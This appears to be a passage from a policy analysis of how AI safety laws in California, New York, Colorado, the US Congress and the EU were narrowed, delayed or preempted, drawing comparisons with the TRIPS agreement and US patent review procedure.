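Critics think industry used these changes to remove the parts of each bill that could prevent an accident. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB 53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Supporters of the final laws, along with some opponents of the early drafts, think legislators were fixing vague or costly duties and getting a first law passed. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as protecting the public while still encouraging innovation. If the critics are right, we would expect legislators to have removed duties that apply before any harm even when they were clear and affordable, whereas the supporters' view implies that legislators tried to clarify or delay a faulty duty before deleting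 it.

The deletion of California's audit requirement fits the critics' account. The committee had already postponed the requirement to 2030 to give a new industry of AI auditors time to grow. That answered the best practical objection, but legislators still deleted it. They may have thought audits would cost too much whenever they began, but a requirement more than four years away could not have burdened anyone soon.

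The deletion of New York's whistleblower section is better evidence that amendments fixed problems in the bill. Bores's office said that state labour law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct. If so, employees lost little protection. Contractors and unpaid advisers may have lost more, because the section explicitly included them and ordinary employment law often does not cover them.

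The ban on unsafe releases is harder to classify. R Street Institute's coalition letter on the RAISE Act, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, objected to the annual audits and pre-release duties. It warned that developers might need approval before releasing a model, but the bill as introduced had no approval step. A developer would have judged its own model, and the attorney general could have sued if that judgement was unreasonable.

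The letter's point about delay and uncertainty was stronger, since neither bill specified how much risk was unreasonable. Courts make similar judgements in negligence cases all the time, though usually after an accident and with past cases to guide them. SB 1047 partly addressed the problem by listing four things for a court to consider, including how a developer's safety plan compared with those of its rivals. New York could have adopted that list, but its final law dropped the ban altogether. Hochul may have opposed any ban, however well drafted, or the negotiators may have concluded that nobody yet knew how to measure the risk.

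The revenue thresholds also do not simply favor the largest companies. California's committee took its $100 million figure from a proposal by Anthropic, one of the few cases in which an official document links a number to a company. Legislators then raised it to $500 million, which did not exempt OpenAI or Anthropic. The increase would mainly benefit a laboratory that raises billions from investors but sells very little. The June version of the RAISE Act would have covered such a laboratory because it counted spending on computing, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also concludes that the switch to revenue narrowed the law's coverage. A revenue test is easier to check, but it may miss a low-revenue developer whose models are just as dangerous.

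Keeping internal risk assessments secret has some merit because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But the July draft already let companies redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, so legislators went further than that concern required. Still, officials may learn more from regular reports to the state than the public would from a heavily redacted document.

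The changes support the critics' account of what was removed, but they do not show that industry caused each removal. Both states dropped clear duties that would have applied before an accident, including California's audits and New York's requirement to report dangerous thefts. Safety plans and the duty to report a deceptive model remained, although they also apply before any harm. These cost companies less than an outside audit or a blocked release, so cost seems to explain the pattern better than hostility to prevention.

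Supporters have a stronger argument that the concessions were necessary. Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill the year before, and Hochul reportedly threatened to do the same. This shows that the governors would not accept everything in the earlier bills, but some of the cuts may not have been needed to get a signature. For example, Hochul accepted a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations and might also have accepted $10 million.

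A modest law can also become the basis for a stronger one, unless Congress overrides it first. Illinois has since required yearly audits, and New York's A. 11636 would add them to the RAISE Act. The bill would require an outside verifier to check whether a large developer had followed its own safety plan, and to publish a summary. Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier with no financial ties to them, and after that only one accredited by the state. They could not make the verifier's payment depend on the result.

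## Moving the decision to another level of government

New York and Illinois can strengthen their AI laws only while Congress lets them, and since 2025 the White House and some members of Congress have been trying to replace state rules with a national standard. Political scientists call this forum shifting, in which one side moves a decision to a legislature, agency or treaty body where it expects a better result. The best-documented example in intellectual property is the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which more than a hundred governments signed in April 1994.

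### How patents became a trade issue

Before TRIPS, two treaties from the 1880s covered patents and copyright across borders. The patent treaty, the Paris Convention, required each country to treat foreign inventors like its own, but let it decide what could be patented and for how long. A country that gave its own citizens no patents on medicines could also refuse them to an American company. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, administered both treaties.

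India used this freedom in its 1970 patent law, which covered methods of making a drug but not the drug itself, so a local company that found another method could sell the same medicine. Drahos and Braithwaite (2004), in *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?*, quote a doctor who had worked in Nepal and found that Indian drugs there cost a tenth to a twentieth of the British price. Edmund Pratt, who ran the drug company Pfizer from 1972 to 1991, complained that it was losing market share because countries like India did not respect its intellectual property. These countries were not breaking any law, and developing countries never accounted for much more than 10 to 12 percent of Pfizer's sales. But Indian companies had begun exporting, and their low prices led to awkward questions about prices elsewhere.

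WIPO was a poor place to seek stronger patent protection. Each member had one vote, and the countries that mostly bought patented goods outnumbered those that sold them. When members met in the early 1980s to revise the Paris Convention, poorer countries pushed for looser patent rules and the talks collapsed. WIPO also had no practical way to punish a country that broke a treaty.

American companies had better prospects in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), under which governments negotiated tariffs. *Private Power, Public Law* (Sell, 2003) describes how they got there, starting with changes in the United States. The country had enforced its own intellectual property laws rather laxly until about 1982, but in 1984 and 1988 Congress added intellectual property to American trade law. The government could then threaten sanctions against countries whose protection it considered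 too weak.

Chile felt this pressure early. To keep medicines affordable, it had refused to grant patents on them, but the American drug industry's association wanted 25 years of protection. In 1990 Chile proposed a new patent law, which the association rejected as inadequate. Chile tried again with a 15-year term, and the association said it was satisfied.

Bargaining like this with one country after another was slow. In 1986 Pfizer and IBM founded the Intellectual Property Committee, made up of the heads of about a dozen American companies, to seek a worldwide agreement. The other members included Merck, Monsanto, General Motors and CBS. The committee was close to what Olson called a privileged group, and small enough for each company to notice what the others contributed. It also bypassed the larger industry associations, where members with less at stake might have slowed it down.

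The committee then joined with UNICE, a European business federation, and Keidanren, its Japanese counterpart. In 1988 the three gave the GATT secretariat a detailed proposal based on the existing laws of rich countries. Government negotiators could start from a finished text. Hall and Deardorff describe lobbyists doing this kind of free work for legislators.

Moving to GATT also changed what a country lost by refusing stronger patents. In a hypothetical example, a country saves $100 million a year by allowing cheap copies of patented medicines and earns $300 million a year in profit from selling clothes to the United States. In WIPO, agreeing to stronger patents would cost it $100 million a year and bring it nothing, so it votes no. In a trade negotiation, the United States can threaten its clothing exports. If refusing would cost it more than $100 million a year in clothing profit, the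 country does better to accept the patents, even though its opinion of them hasn't changed.

TRIPS became a condition of joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), GATT's successor. Members must grant 20-year patents in nearly every field of technology, including medicines, and protect software with copyright. If a country loses a dispute over patents and does not comply with the ruling, the WTO can authorise sanctions on its goods. Sell concludes that the companies got most of what they wanted.

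### Governments had their own reasons

Drahos and Braithwaite blame a failure of democracy. In their account, a small group of men captured American trade policy, and American trade power then overcame the resistance of poorer countries. Sell gives the companies less credit. She began with the story of twelve remarkably effective executives but concluded that it was convincing only if one ignored the historical context.

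Sell's best evidence is that the same companies were disappointed by the agreement on protecting foreign investment, which came out of the same round of negotiations as TRIPS. Pfizer was a leader in both campaigns, with much the same wealth and contacts, so these cannot explain the difference. Sell thinks the companies succeeded on patents partly because American officials were already worried about competitiveness, and the companies offered stronger intellectual property protection as a remedy for the country's trade problems.

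Pratt's own recollections support this. In *Intellectual Property Rights and International Trade*, an excerpt from a speech, he says that the government asked industry for specific proposals and that the US Trade Representative suggested working with the European and Japanese federations. Pratt was praising cooperation between business and government to a business audience, so he may have made officials sound keener than they were. But if he is roughly right, the government was recruiting allies as well as responding to pressure. It still let companies with a large stake draft the proposal.

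Poorer countries had reasons to sign too. Rich countries offered them better access for farm goods and textiles, and some officials in poorer countries hoped local inventors would eventually benefit. Drahos and Braithwaite doubt that either gain came close to making up for what these countries gave up. In the 1970s, people in developing countries held about 1 percent of the world's 3.5 million patents. Sell adds that these governments were under heavy economic pressure and did not fully understand what TRIPS would do. Still, TRIPS was part of a larger trade deal, and a government could reasonably accept a bad patent agreement if the whole deal was worth having. A country's signature is therefore weak evidence that it wanted TRIPS.

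### From a ban on state laws to federal duties

The campaign to override state AI laws initially offered almost nothing in return. A clause in a 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, considers the vote a clear rejection but argues that pressure to centralise authority has persisted.

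Congress has deregulated before by using preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 1978 it loosened federal control of airlines and barred states from regulating their fares, routes and services, because it expected competition to serve passengers better. LawAI, a legal research institute, sees nothing inherently wrong with that approach but objects to the breadth of the 2025 clause, which covered nearly any state rule on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions.

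President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and in December he signed an executive order titled Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. In it he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states' broadband funding. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Jung (2026) concludes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state laws will take a bipartisan deal.

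In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the ten-year ban, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had supported more oversight of AI, offered a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal safety duties with a three-year override of state laws on developing AI models. The FRONTIER Act followed in July. By mid-September members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

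The Senate was also negotiating a bill that month. The draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). An Anthropic draft that leaked in October would also have overridden some state laws.

In November, while Trahan was revising the June draft, House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a different approach, the SAFE AI Act. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes a bill that would provide for safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could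 adopt stronger rules.

| Proposal | Federal safety duties | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Budget clause, 2025 | Almost none | Bars enforcement of most AI laws for ten years |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None | Lawsuits and financial pressure |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care, power to block models | Overrides state AI laws |
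| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, outside checks, emergency power to stop models | States can go further |

Later proposals offered more federal regulation than the 2025 clause had. This may be because the Senate vote showed how little support there was for removing state laws without replacing them, because the risks had begun to look more serious, or both. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) notes that Trahan attributed her support for the draft to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company announced in April with unprecedented hacking abilities.

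None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. They take control in January. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own plan and not necessarily from Trahan's deal. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

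### A national minimum and a national maximum

A federal safety law can set a minimum, which states may exceed, or a maximum, which they may not. Suppose Congress requires every frontier developer to publish a safety plan, and a state also requires developers to have each new model tested before release. The state's testing requirement would stand only if the federal law set a minimum.

If the federal law is a minimum, a developer must publish a plan and also follow the state's testing rule. The state's rule might protect people elsewhere too, because a company will probably sell the model it tested for one state in the others. If the federal law is a maximum, the state's testing rule is void and the developer only has to publish a plan. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the June draft would have voided state testing rules but still let states regulate how people use AI.

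Companies that want uniform rules have a good reason to prefer a federal maximum, because a federal minimum lets each state add its own requirements. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the June draft, warned that such a patchwork could leave the country behind China. A maximum can also be strict. If Congress required testing everywhere, residents of a state that lost its own testing law would lose little protection.

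The June draft sets a maximum for only some subjects. According to *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), no state could keep or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before releasing the model, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce general laws, such as negligence law, and rules on the sale or use of a model after release. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes this division as a single federal baseline that largely preserves state authority over consumer uses.

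Courts would probably have to decide where the boundary lies between regulating sales and regulating development. A state could, for example, ban companies from offering residents any model that had not passed a safety test. The state would argue that it was regulating sales, which the draft allows. A developer would reply that the rule dictated how developers decide whether to release a model, which the draft counts as development.

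Bullock, who works at LawAI, thinks courts would read the override to cover more than the three existing frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. No earlier preemption statute has used the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have little precedent to follow. A reply to Bullock, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, argues that he overlooks the word "model". The draft bans regulating the development of AI models, which is narrower than a ban on regulating AI development. Bullock says that if the sponsors intend to replace only the three frontier laws, they could amend the draft to say so, and he would then find the bargain very reasonable.

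### Would one national rule be weaker?

The June draft is stronger than state law on some provisions and weaker on others. The table compares it with the most demanding rule among the three states. The federal column also draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Provision | Most demanding state rule | June 2026 federal draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Illinois: yearly | By federally licensed auditors, who also judge whether the safety plan is adequate; the duty ends after three years |
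| Incident reports | New York: 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | New York and Illinois: $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day |
| Whistleblowers | California: safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger | All employees and contractors, but only for reporting a breach of federal law |

If a developer went 90 days without hiring an auditor, the daily federal fine could add up to $90 million. Illinois could fine it $1 million if a court counted the whole period as a first violation. After ten days, the federal fine could exceed the cost of an audit, using the earlier guess of $10 million. The federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general could also seek court orders, a remedy New York dropped from its own law.

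The draft is less clear about what happens after an auditor finds a problem. Bullock points out that a developer could hire an auditor, open its records and then perhaps ignore the recommendations. The draft also makes a licensed auditor immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it has audited. The only exception is wilful misconduct, and an auditor who followed the federal rules could not be guilty of that. Immunity might persuade more firms to enter a risky new business, but it removes one reason for them to be careful.

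The federal draft's whistleblower rule covers more people than California's but fewer kinds of danger. An engineer might discover that a lawful experiment could help someone make a biological weapon. California protects her if her job involves safety and she reports the danger. The federal draft would not, because nobody broke a federal law. If a court decided that the override covered California's rule, she would lose her protection. Bullock reports that Trahan's office has indicated it might fix both this gap and the one in the audit section.

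The best argument for a national rule is that the federal government can do things states cannot. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and follow accepted standards, but few standards exist for auditing AI safety. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient with the companies that pay them. Under the federal draft, an agency could write rules on conflicts of interest, revoke an auditor's licence and require more informative safety plans. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a brief, general account of how it manages risk.

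The strength of these powers depends on who uses them. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would write many of the rules, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. The White House was also sceptical of strict requirements in June, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). If Lutnick's department did little, states would have to wait up to three years to fill the gap.

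But federal officials can be much harsher than any state. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The department acted without a statute written for AI, and the company had no formal way to object. Bullock thinks this shows why Congress should act. The episode also gives developers a reason to accept a federal safety law, since a predictable licence or audit could cost them less than a sudden order.

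When one state backs down, another can still act, and a federal maximum would remove that advantage. California's legislators deleted their audit requirement in 2025, and Illinois passed one afterwards. On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) sent Congress a letter asking it to remove the override from the draft, warning that it would restrict them while AI was advancing quickly. Legislators have an interest in defending their own powers, but the near-even split between the parties suggests that the letter was not partisan.

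The three-year limit reduces the risk, though perhaps by less than it seems. In 1998 Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group already thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The audit duty would also end after three years. If Congress renewed the override but not the audit duty, Illinois could not require audits and nobody else would.

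The draft's daily fines and licensed auditors suggest that its preemption is not meant only to weaken safety law. The 2025 clause looks much more like an attempt only to weaken it. The best test of a national bill is whether it replaces each state duty it removes with a federal duty of similar strength that lasts at least as long.

### Where the comparison with TRIPS fails

TRIPS could only raise protection, because it set a minimum and left countries free to give patent owners more. Federal preemption of state laws can raise or lower safety duties, depending on what Congress puts in their place. The companies behind TRIPS wanted rights for themselves, so a minimum with no upper limit suited them. AI developers, however, must carry out the safety duties, so those who fear strict states have reason to want a maximum.

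The people affected also have more say over Congress than Chileans had over American trade policy. Californians elect 52 members of the House, and the state legislators who wrote in June could appeal to members of Congress from their own states. Congress also could not threaten a state's clothing exports to make it accept the override, although the executive order's threat to broadband funding works in a similar way.

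Congress could also reverse a mistake more easily than WTO members could. A later Congress could repeal an override with an ordinary law, or let it expire. Changing TRIPS takes broad agreement among WTO members, who have made only modest adjustments since adopting the Doha Declaration on public health in 2001.

Like TRIPS, the June draft is a package. Its 45 sections include research funding, scholarships and stronger penalties for fraud. A member of Congress who dislikes the override might vote for the draft to get the scholarships, much as a government might have accepted patent rules in order to sell more textiles. The evidence of company influence is much weaker for the June draft than for TRIPS. The Intellectual Property Committee's 1988 proposal is public, and Pratt was proud of his part in it. Technology firms praised the June draft, but that does not show that they wrote any of it.

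### The White House Accord

Decisions can also move from law to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed a set of such commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

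A voluntary commitment can take effect faster than a law. If the companies keep to the timetable, they will have auditors about three months after signing. California's drafters had planned to require auditors only from 2030, and they later deleted the requirement. The White House can also revise the commitments without finding 60 votes in the Senate. In June, Trump had also asked developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Obernolte and Trahan in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They wrote that many people were asking whether the law could keep up.

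The disadvantage is that companies can leave a voluntary agreement or never sign it. No statute sets a fine for missing the December deadline. Officials could still pressure a company through government contracts or export controls, but they could also decide not to, and the public would have no legislative vote or amendment to examine. The problem Bullock sees in Illinois, where companies pay auditors who want to be hired again, could arise here too.

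The Accord leaves state laws in force, so Illinois can still require audits from a company that abandons its commitment. The Accord may have a larger effect on Congress. Yew and Judge's argument about voluntary standards implies that companies could cite their new auditors as proof that no audit law is necessary. But once the six companies have paid for audits, an audit law would add less to their costs.

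## Weakening a law after it has passed

A safety duty that survives the legislature and the governor still has to take effect, and its requirements can change before and after it does. New York rewrote its AI law after the governor had signed it. More often officials, standards committees or later legislators make the changes, in five main ways:

- Postponed dates: lawmakers keep the duty but move the day it starts.
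- Technical standards: a statute sets a general goal, such as accuracy, and a committee writes the test for meeting it. A lax test weakens the duty, and an unfinished one gives lawmakers a reason to postpone it.
- Guidance: officials explain how they will interpret a term. In 2026 the European Commission issued draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. A system that falls outside the category escapes most of the EU's duties.
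- Small enforcement budgets: the duty stays the same, but too few officials check whether companies comply.
- Simplification: legislators amend the law to cut paperwork, and sometimes cut duties along with it.

Any of these can also improve a law. Clear guidance may stop companies from exploiting a vague term, and a short delay may be better than a duty nobody can meet.

### Which reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened after the US Congress passed reforms that organised interests had opposed, including airline deregulation in 1978 and the Tax Reform Act of 1986. Airline deregulation lasted. Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their businesses around competition, so few companies could have gone back to the old system. The 1986 tax law closed many loopholes but left Congress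 free to open new ones, and hardly anyone had built a business that depended on the loopholes staying closed. Congress soon began adding tax breaks again.

Patashnik concluded that a reform lasts if it breaks up the arrangements that served the old interests and gives companies or other groups a reason to invest in the new rules. Popularity on the day of the vote helps much less, because attention fades. A vote on a bill has a date, a sponsor and a result for newspapers to report. Later decisions are scattered across consultations and committee meetings, and the sponsors have often moved on. Companies keep following these decisions because they have to comply with them. Culpepper's work on quiet politics suggests that business would do well at this stage.

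Patashnik's argument also suggests that postponing a duty before it starts endangers it more than suspending it later. Once an audit rule has run for two years, auditors and the companies that have paid them both have reasons to defend it, while a rule that has never applied has few such defenders.

### The patent review procedure

American patent law shows how much officials can change without amending a statute. In 2011 Congress created inter partes review, a procedure for challenging patents that the US Patent and Trademark Office should not have granted. A challenger files a petition arguing that earlier patents or publications described the invention. If the Office accepts the petition, a panel of its judges reviews the patent and can cancel it. The procedure usually costs far less than a trial in court.

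Congress barred the Office from accepting petitions with no reasonable likelihood of success, but did not require it to accept all the others. It also made the Office's decision whether to accept a petition final, with no ordinary appeal. For years the Office accepted most petitions. Quinn Emanuel's *Trends in IPR Institution Rates Under Director Squires* (2026) reports a share of over two-thirds in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

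In February 2025 the Office's acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, withdrew 2022 guidance that had limited when petitions could be refused for reasons other than their merits. In March she began deciding requests for such refusals herself, and let owners of older patents argue that they had "settled expectations". On 20 October her successor, John Squires, took over all decisions on whether to start a review, according to *PTAB Announces New Institution Policy, and Proposes Rule Barring Parallel Challenges* (Carrano, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). Panels of judges had made those decisions since 2012.

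The figures below come from RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion*, Crouch's *So You're Telling Me There's a Chance* (2025), and IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026). They cover different sets of cases, so only the large changes are informative.

| Period | Share of petitions accepted |
|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 68% |
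| April to June 2025 | 42% |
| July to September 2025 | 23% |
| First 105 petitions processed under Squires, to 1 December 2025 | 4% |
| February 2026 | About 37% |

The acceptance rate alone understates the drop in reviews, because challengers also filed far fewer petitions. They filed 1,357 petitions of all types in 2024, or 113 a month, according to RPX's *AIA Review Petitions Plummeted in Q4 Following Changes Limiting IPR*. From February to May 2026 they filed 125, or 31 a month, based on the difference between the totals in USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics January 2026* (2026) and *PTAB Trial Statistics May 2026* (2026). If the Office accepted 40 percent of those, about 12 reviews a month would go ahead, compared with about 77 at the earlier filing and acceptance rates.

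Supporters of the limits want to stop challengers from attacking the same patent repeatedly, or in court and at the Office at once. An owner who has relied on a patent for ten years may also have built a business on it. Opponents reply that a company has no reason to examine an old patent until somebody sues over it, so protecting patents because of their age protects weak ones too. They also complain of uncertainty. *Squires' Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty At PTAB* (Kass, 2026) reports 24 cases in which Squires let a petition through to review on its merits and later decided he should have refused it.

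The limits may have helped inventors whose applications the Office has rejected, because the same judges hear their appeals. IPWatchdog reports that the average wait for these appeals fell from 28 months in May 2025 to just over 9 in April 2026. Fewer reviews probably freed some of the judges' time, though the figures do not measure how much.

Large companies were on both sides of this dispute. Electronics and software companies such as Apple and Google have used the procedure heavily, and about two-thirds of recent petitions concern electrical or computer patents. Drug makers and companies that earn their income from licence fees generally prefer patents that are hard to cancel. The procedure had the kind of defenders that Patashnik recommends, rich companies that had relied on it for more than a decade, but they could not protect it from an official with the discretion to refuse petitions.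 An AI law under which a regulator "may" order an audit or block a release has the same weakness.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act regulated AI according to its use. It classed software that screens job applicants as high-risk but set no separate requirements for the language model inside it. Parliament and the member governments later added a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

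AI developers resisted EU rules for their models. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk. In November 2023, near the end of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for such models with codes of conduct. France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral, as did Germany in Aleph Alpha. Birhane and colleagues note that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it.

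The three governments did not get their way. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to notify the Commission, assess severe risks and reduce them. But it leaves the details to a code of practice, which developers helped to draft and do not have to sign. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis that found the drafters weakened the code at each stage, until protections for human rights became optional. The Act itself still requires these developers to address threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

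The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order changes, have a model withdrawn or fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's.

How much force this has depends on the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces it. The Commission says the office will keep using "technical compliance dialogues" with developers first. The research group Pour Demain considers the office's staffing and budget inadequate, and its report recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission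 has been hiring.

By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter in which researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament call on the EU to build its own capacity to check what developers report, because the strictest duties depend largely on what companies declare about themselves.

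### Missing standards and the Digital Omnibus

The Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without a standard, it has to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means, and regulators may disagree.

The Commission asked two European standards bodies for these documents in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They did not publish the first standard, on quality management, until October 2026.

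On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the agreed text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

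The table follows the final text of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| | Duty | Before the Omnibus | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delayed** | High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| **Delayed** | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
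| **Delayed** | Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| **Reduced** | Staff knowledge of AI | Ensure a sufficient level, as far as possible | Support its development, with no set level |
| **Reduced** | High-risk AI in machinery | The Act's own rules | Comparable rules under machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
| **Reduced** | Maximum fines for mid-sized companies | The higher of a fixed sum and a share of turnover | The lower of the two |
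| **Intact** | General-purpose models | Enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Same |
| **Intact** | Telling users they are dealing with AI; labelling deepfakes | From 2 August 2026 | Same |
| **Added** | Ban on AI for making sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | From 2 December 2026 |

Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The Omnibus did not change that date either.

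The change to fines makes the maximum for mid-sized companies the lower of two limits instead of the higher. For many violations, those limits are €15 million and 3 percent of turnover. A mid-sized company with a turnover of €100 million could once have been fined up to €15 million, and now faces at most €3 million.

The delay can also permanently exempt some systems, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. For example, a company that starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk rules under the original dates. Now it can sell the same program to private employers in 2035 without meeting them, because the exemption covers later copies of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason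 to launch before the deadline and to avoid improving a product afterwards.

The amendments also strengthened enforcement. The AI Office now supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own model, and AI built into the largest online platforms. For those systems, it can inspect offices, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. The new bans covered "nudification" apps, which many voters had heard of. So public attention can return after a law passes, and the part of the Omnibus that was easiest to explain became stricter.

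Critics disagree about how much the Omnibus weakened the Act. Birhane and colleagues point to reports that the Commission adopted industry's call for simplification uncritically. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act regulates too much, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly delay its requirements. Her description is close to the text on the high-risk rules, where most of the duties remain. Companies that find those duties too heavy now have until December 2027 to seek further cuts.

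### Colorado's 2024 AI Act

Colorado went further and repealed its law before it applied. The 2024 act covered AI used in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a home or medical care. Businesses would have had to take care to prevent discrimination by the AI, assess its impact and manage its risks. The act was a consumer protection law that had little to do with catastrophic accidents, but it used some of the same tools as AI safety law.

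- May 2024: Governor Jared Polis signs the act despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). It is due to start in February 2026.
- 2025: attempts to amend it fail, and legislators move the start to 30 June 2026.
- Spring 2026: with a federal lawsuit under way and a replacement on its way, the attorney general says he will not enforce the original act that summer, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports.
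- 14 May 2026: Polis signs a new law, SB 26-189, that repeals and replaces the act.
- 1 January 2027: the new law takes effect, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's replacement for its AI Act drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Other anti-discrimination law still applies. What remains is mostly notice, record-keeping and human review. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the state has turned from regulating the technology to regulating its results. That fairly describes the rights people gain when an automated decision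 goes against them. But an impact assessment could have caught a biased system before it rejected anyone, and the new law has no substitute for that.

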